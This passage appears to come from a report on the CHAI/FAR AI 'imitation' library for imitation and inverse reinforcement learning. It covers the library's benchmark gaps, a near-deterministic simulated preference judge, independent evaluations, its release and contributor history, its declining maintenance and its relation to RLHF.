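Gleave's team wrote in their paper's abstract that the implementations "have been benchmarked against previous results", but the results table covers only four of the seven, omitting density estimation, MCE IRL and preference comparison. The table could not have included MCE IRL, which needs a list of every state, but it could have included the other two. The version 1.0 benchmark omits those two and SQIL.

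Preference comparison is the most important gap because it is the library's only method for learning from judgements. In December 2023, a maintainer opened a draft pull request to fill it, *PC Benchmarks* (#832; ernestum, 2023). The last comment, from January 2024, lists the settings to search, with a budget of 1,000 comparisons and up to 10 million training steps per run, but contains no results. The pull request was still an unmerged draft in June 2026.

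A defect makes the library's own tests of preference comparison harder to interpret. The simulated judge is supposed to make occasional mistakes, and more when two segments are similar. In practice it makes hardly any, as timokau (2023) reported in issue #821, *SyntheticGatherer often gives nearly deterministic feedback*. The judge's choices follow the Bradley–Terry formula, with the segments' true returns in place of the learned ones. It picks the better segment 73% of the time if the returns differ by 1, and 98% of the time if they differ by 4. But returns are sums over many steps, so a segment that is better by just 0.1 per step is ahead by 10 over the default 100 steps, and the judge picks it 99.995% of the time.

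This removes information as well as noise. When judges sometimes disagree with themselves, the reward network can learn how much better one segment is than another from how often they pick each one. It can learn only which segment is better from a judge that always picks the better one.

How much this matters in practice is uncertain. *Can You Rely on Synthetic Labellers in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning?* compared simulated labels with those from a crowd on standing, walking and running tasks. The simulated labels were a good substitute for human ones only in some circumstances, but policies could perform about equally well even when the two sets of labels did not agree closely.

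timokau proposed rescaling the returns or using a different model of the judge. A maintainer promised to review the code within weeks, but the issue was still open about a year later, according to Ecosyste.ms' *HumanCompatibleAI/imitation issues and pull requests*. The tutorial from imitation uses the same judge with its default settings, so a newcomer who follows it gets this behaviour without any warning. The list of open issues also includes a user's report that GAIL does not train on images, a kind of input that neither benchmark tested.

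### Tests outside the two benchmarks

Freire and colleagues tested an early version of the library on their toy tasks in 2020, with 15 seeds and mostly default settings. Its GAIL implementation did at least as well as the one in Stable Baselines on every task. Its AIRL implementation came close to the expert at tracing a parabola, where Fu's code did worse than random, but Fu's code did better at navigating to a goal on a grid. The library's developers took part, so the test was not independent. The preference comparison code in the test came from another repository, so its results don't measure the version in *imitation*.

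In an independent test, *Buzz, Choose, Forget* (Claeys, Kerjean and Loubes, 2025) used the library's algorithms to imitate 80 honeybees choosing between the two arms of a Y-shaped maze. The arm with more visual symbols always held the reward. Each bee made 22 to 40 choices. The researchers measured how far each algorithm's behaviour departed from the bee's, and the table gives the lowest and highest mean squared error across five groups of bees.

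| Algorithm | Error |
|---|---|
| AIRL | 0 |
| Behavioural cloning | 2.9–26.7 |
| DAgger | 9.7–25.8 |
| SQIL | 9.8–26.2 |
| GAIL | 23.2–47.7 |
| Density estimation | 15.3–115.7 |
| Preference comparison | 24.5–284 |
| MCE IRL | 49.5–374 |

The three algorithms at the bottom did badly because they learned to pick the rewarded arm of the maze, whereas real bees often picked the wrong one. For preference comparison, this would be expected if the judgements came from the library's simulated judge, which compares true rewards and doesn't use any information about bees. A high error here is therefore weak evidence of a fault in the code.

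AIRL's perfect score is harder to interpret. Claeys and colleagues had no reason to favour AIRL, since they were introducing a rival method, whose best version had errors of 1.5 to 4.5. But bees are erratic, and an algorithm that reproduces every choice of all 80 bees may have memorised those choices. The state included the trial number, which would have made memorising easier.

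## Who built, maintained and used it?

Researchers at CHAI wrote most of the library before 2022. A larger team that included FAR AI staff then brought it to a stable release in October 2023. Development almost stopped after that, but people have continued to download the library.

The team created the repository on 8 December 2018. In July 2019, CHAI announced the library, credited Steven Wang, Adam Gleave and Sam Toyer, and called the code "extensible and benchmarked". That description was optimistic, since the first numbered version came ten months later and imitation's *Release Notes* (2023) describe that version's four algorithms as "prototype versions". The dates below are from Ecosyste.ms.

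| Version | Date | Main changes |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1.0 | May 2020 | prototypes of AIRL, GAIL, behavioural cloning and DAgger |
| 0.1.1 | September 2020 | last version for TensorFlow 1 |
| 0.2.0 | March 2021 | first version for PyTorch |
| 0.3.0 | July 2022 | preference comparison, Windows support, no more need for JAX |
| 0.3.1 | July 2022 | groups of reward networks trained together |
| 0.3.2 | November 2022 | no release notes |
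| 0.4.0 | July 2023 | tutorials, automated tests on macOS |
| 1.0.0 | October 2023 | Gymnasium, SQIL, new benchmark results |
| 1.0.1 | January 2025 | one bug fix, documentation |

After 16 months without a release, the team published five versions in the 15 months from July 2022. FAR AI was founded in 2022, which may partly explain the faster pace. The 2022 paper appeared midway through these releases, five days before version 0.3.2.

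The project was less active in 2025 than version 1.0.1 suggests. According to Ecosyste.ms' *Recent Releases of imitation*, that version contains nine pull requests, all by Maximilian Ernestus and mostly about documentation and tests. The bug fix, #831, stops the library from putting data on the wrong device when a computer has more than one. GitHub numbers pull requests in order, and #832 dates from December 2023, so Ernestus must have proposed the fix by then, at least a year before users of the packaged version got it.

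### Keeping up with other software

Much of the team's work came from changes in software it didn't control. The first was the move from TensorFlow 1, an older neural-network framework, to PyTorch. Code for one does not run on the other, so the team had to rewrite its networks and training steps. *imitation* could not have built on SB3 without this move. The first PyTorch version came about six months after the last TensorFlow one.

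The MCE IRL algorithm took longer to move to PyTorch. It used JAX, a third framework, until Toyer rewrote it in time for version 0.3.0. That release also began storing demonstrations as plain numerical arrays so that files would still load in later versions. The library had previously used Python's "pickle" format, which can fail to load after the code changes.

The library next moved from Gym to Gymnasium, which the nonprofit Farama Foundation maintains. Ernestus made the change for version 1.0.0. The two interfaces are similar but not interchangeable. A Gymnasium environment returns five values after each step, while older versions of Gym returned four, because Gymnasium distinguishes episodes that ended naturally from those that ran out of time.

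The team removed MuJoCo, the physics simulator behind the robot benchmarks, as a requirement in version 0.4.0, and Gleave later removed it from a SQIL tutorial, so newcomers could try the library without it. The robots in the seals package still need it. Ernestus reported in an open issue that seals does not work with MuJoCo 3.1.1 (Ecosyste.ms, *HumanCompatibleAI/seals issues and pull requests*).

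Some of this work was minor. For example, a contributor opened an issue as a reminder to delete a workaround called `FloatReward` after SB3's next release. Ernestus deleted it in version 1.0.1, a change no user would notice.

About six of the 23 pull requests listed for version 1.0.0 let users do something new, such as train with SQIL or have a person choose an agent's actions. Most of the rest were upkeep that repaired tests, updated dependencies or improved the tutorials, but a few produced the benchmark, which was central to the library's purpose.

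### Who did the work

Wang and Gleave had made 65% of the library's 657 commits (saved sets of changes) as of May 2025, according to Ecosyste.ms. Other people had taken over the work by the last two releases.

| Contributor | Commits | Pull requests in 1.0.0 and 1.0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Steven Wang | 258 | 0 |
| Adam Gleave | 166 | 2 |
| Maximilian Ernestus | 50 | 17 |
| Nevan Wichers | 30 | 0 |
| Juan Rocamonde | 20 | 0 |
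| Sam Toyer | 17 | 0 |
| Everyone else | 116 | 13 |

A commit can correct a typo or add a whole algorithm, so the first column is only a rough measure of effort. It also mostly reflects the early years. RepositoryStats (2025) counted 196 commits from January 2022 onwards, which leaves about 460, or 70% of the total, for the first three years.

The 2022 paper lists ten authors, who together made 82% of the commits. Wang made the most commits but is listed fifth, and Wichers, who made the fourth most, is not an author. Stuart Russell is listed but made no commits. The author list may still be fair, because design, supervision and code review take time and leave no commits.

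Several of these people worked on the library as part of a research job or a degree. According to FAR AI's page for *imitation*, Scott Emmons was a PhD candidate at Berkeley when the paper came out, Rocamonde was a research fellow at FAR AI, and Nora Belrose was a research engineer there. PythonFix's *imitation 1.0.0* credits the package to "Center for Human-Compatible AI and Google" but doesn't describe Google's role.

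The paper has no funding statement, and the repository has no donation links. The organisations that employed or trained the contributors therefore seem to have paid for much of the work through salaries and student funding. This can produce a lot of code quickly, but it leaves nobody obliged to answer bug reports after the contributors' jobs or degrees end.

### Finished or neglected?

In 2022, *imitation* reported 103 approved pull requests in six months. By February 2025, RepositoryStats had counted 446 merged pull requests in total. If the team merged nearly everything it approved, almost a quarter of them came from those six months.

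According to Ecosyste.ms, people opened three pull requests in the year to August 2025, and the maintainers merged none of them. Two were closed an average of 24 seconds after they were opened, which suggests that someone submitted them by mistake. The maintainers therefore probably left only one serious proposal unmerged. Contributors had largely stopped offering changes, perhaps because earlier offers had gone unanswered.

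Bug reports are a better test, because users run into bugs whether or not anyone is working on the code. The project received nine new issues in the same year, six of them labelled as bugs, and only one was closed by the end of August. The new issues averaged 0.4 comments, compared with 2.2 in Ecosyste.ms' longer record of the project. Ecosyste.ms listed no active maintainers. At that point 95 issues and pull requests were open, and by June 2026 there were 97. The code had not changed since 7 January 2025.

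The library was arguably finished. GAIL, AIRL and DAgger come from papers that are many years old, and a correct implementation doesn't need new features. The maintainers called version 1.0.0 the "first stable release", and by February 2025 they had closed 273 of 346 issues. Frequent changes would also make the library a worse baseline, since researchers want the same code to give the same result next year.

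The list of open pull requests is hard to reconcile with this. An Ecosyste.ms copy from early 2025 shows 14 as open, but three (#772, #774 and #775) appear in the release notes for version 1.0.0, so the team had merged them. The other 11 appear in no release notes. One would make the adversarial algorithm match the original paper's version, and another would reduce the excessive memory use of preference comparison. A third only corrects a link in the AIRL tutorial and would have taken very little time to review.

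Users had also begun to submit fixes. One reported that a policy would not load and submitted a fix, and another submitted one for an error when saving data to disk. Version 1.0.1, released about six months later, included neither fix.

The software around the library has continued to change. SB3's developers were still changing its code in May 2026, according to Ecosyste.ms. The imitation package lists Python 3.8 to 3.10 as its supported versions, while Farama Foundation's *gymnasium 1.3.0* (2026) requires Python 3.10 or later. Python 3.10 is therefore the only listed version that suits both, and Python's developers had scheduled support for it to end in October 2026. The library may well run on newer versions, but its maintainers have not listed them.

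The library is therefore better described as neglected, at least since early 2024. Even finished software needs someone to merge small fixes and test it against new versions of its dependencies. Archiving a repository is the usual way to show on GitHub that a project has ended, and the maintainers haven't done that either. Researchers can still get reliable results by using and reporting the versions of Python, SB3 and Gymnasium that were current when 1.0.0 came out.

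The alternatives may be no better. In March 2025, *Introducing CleanIL for Imitation and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* described the supply of libraries in this field as "quite bleak", with the sole exception of *imitation*, which had received one commit in the previous year. The release two months earlier may have made the project look more active than it was, or the standard for comparison may have been low.

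### Who used it

Stable-Baselines3 (SB3) has probably brought the library more users than anything else. According to *imitation*, SB3's developers dropped their own imitation learning code in favour of this library. SB3's guide *Imitation Learning* now directs readers to it. SB3 had over 13,000 stars (GitHub's bookmarks) in May 2026, so its recommendation reaches many people who have never heard of CHAI.

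The library's star count grew while its code did not change. It had 1,127 stars when version 1.0.0 was current, 1,576 in August 2025 and about 1,800 in mid-2026. In May 2025, Ecosyste.ms ranked it second by stars among projects labelled *inverse reinforcement learning*, behind DI-engine, a general RL framework with more than twice as many.

Downloads are a better measure of use than stars, which mainly show interest. Ecosyste.ms recorded 3,905 downloads in a month in August 2025, but the number of people could be far smaller because automated testing systems often download a package again for every run. It also lists only two published packages and ten repositories that depend on the library. This is surely an undercount, since people often keep research code private or release it without a formal list of dependencies.

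Individual projects show what people did with the library more clearly than citations do, since a paper can cite software in its review of earlier work without running it. In alignment research, Freire and colleagues used the library to diagnose faults in its algorithms. Claeys and colleagues used it for baselines in their honeybee study, as Gleave's team had intended. They had no part in building the library, and their subject is far from AI safety.

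A third use is to build a new algorithm from the existing parts. Around the start of 2024, the user mertalbaba opened a pull request titled "RILE file is created by copying AIRL file", which Ecosyste.ms lists as closed. AIRL's file is a sensible starting point for a new adversarial method because the shared trainer keeps it short.

### Language models

Version 0.3.0 of imitation added preference comparison in July 2022, four months before ChatGPT made a related technique, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), famous. Companies use RLHF to train chatbots, applying the same idea to comparisons between pairs of answers. The reward network in RLHF, usually called a reward model, often uses the same Bradley–Terry formula.

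The similarity doesn't go much further. *imitation* relies on SB3, which is designed for much smaller networks than language models. The library's built-in judge needs the environment's true reward, which doesn't exist for a helpful answer to a question. A researcher would have to replace the judge, the reward network and the RL code, leaving little of the library except its training loop. The release notes don't mention language models.

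Specialised libraries do this work instead. TRL, a well-known example from the AI company Hugging Face, trains a reward model directly on pairs of preferred and rejected answers and includes several methods for updating the language model itself. *imitation* is more useful for studying preference learning on small tasks with a known reward.
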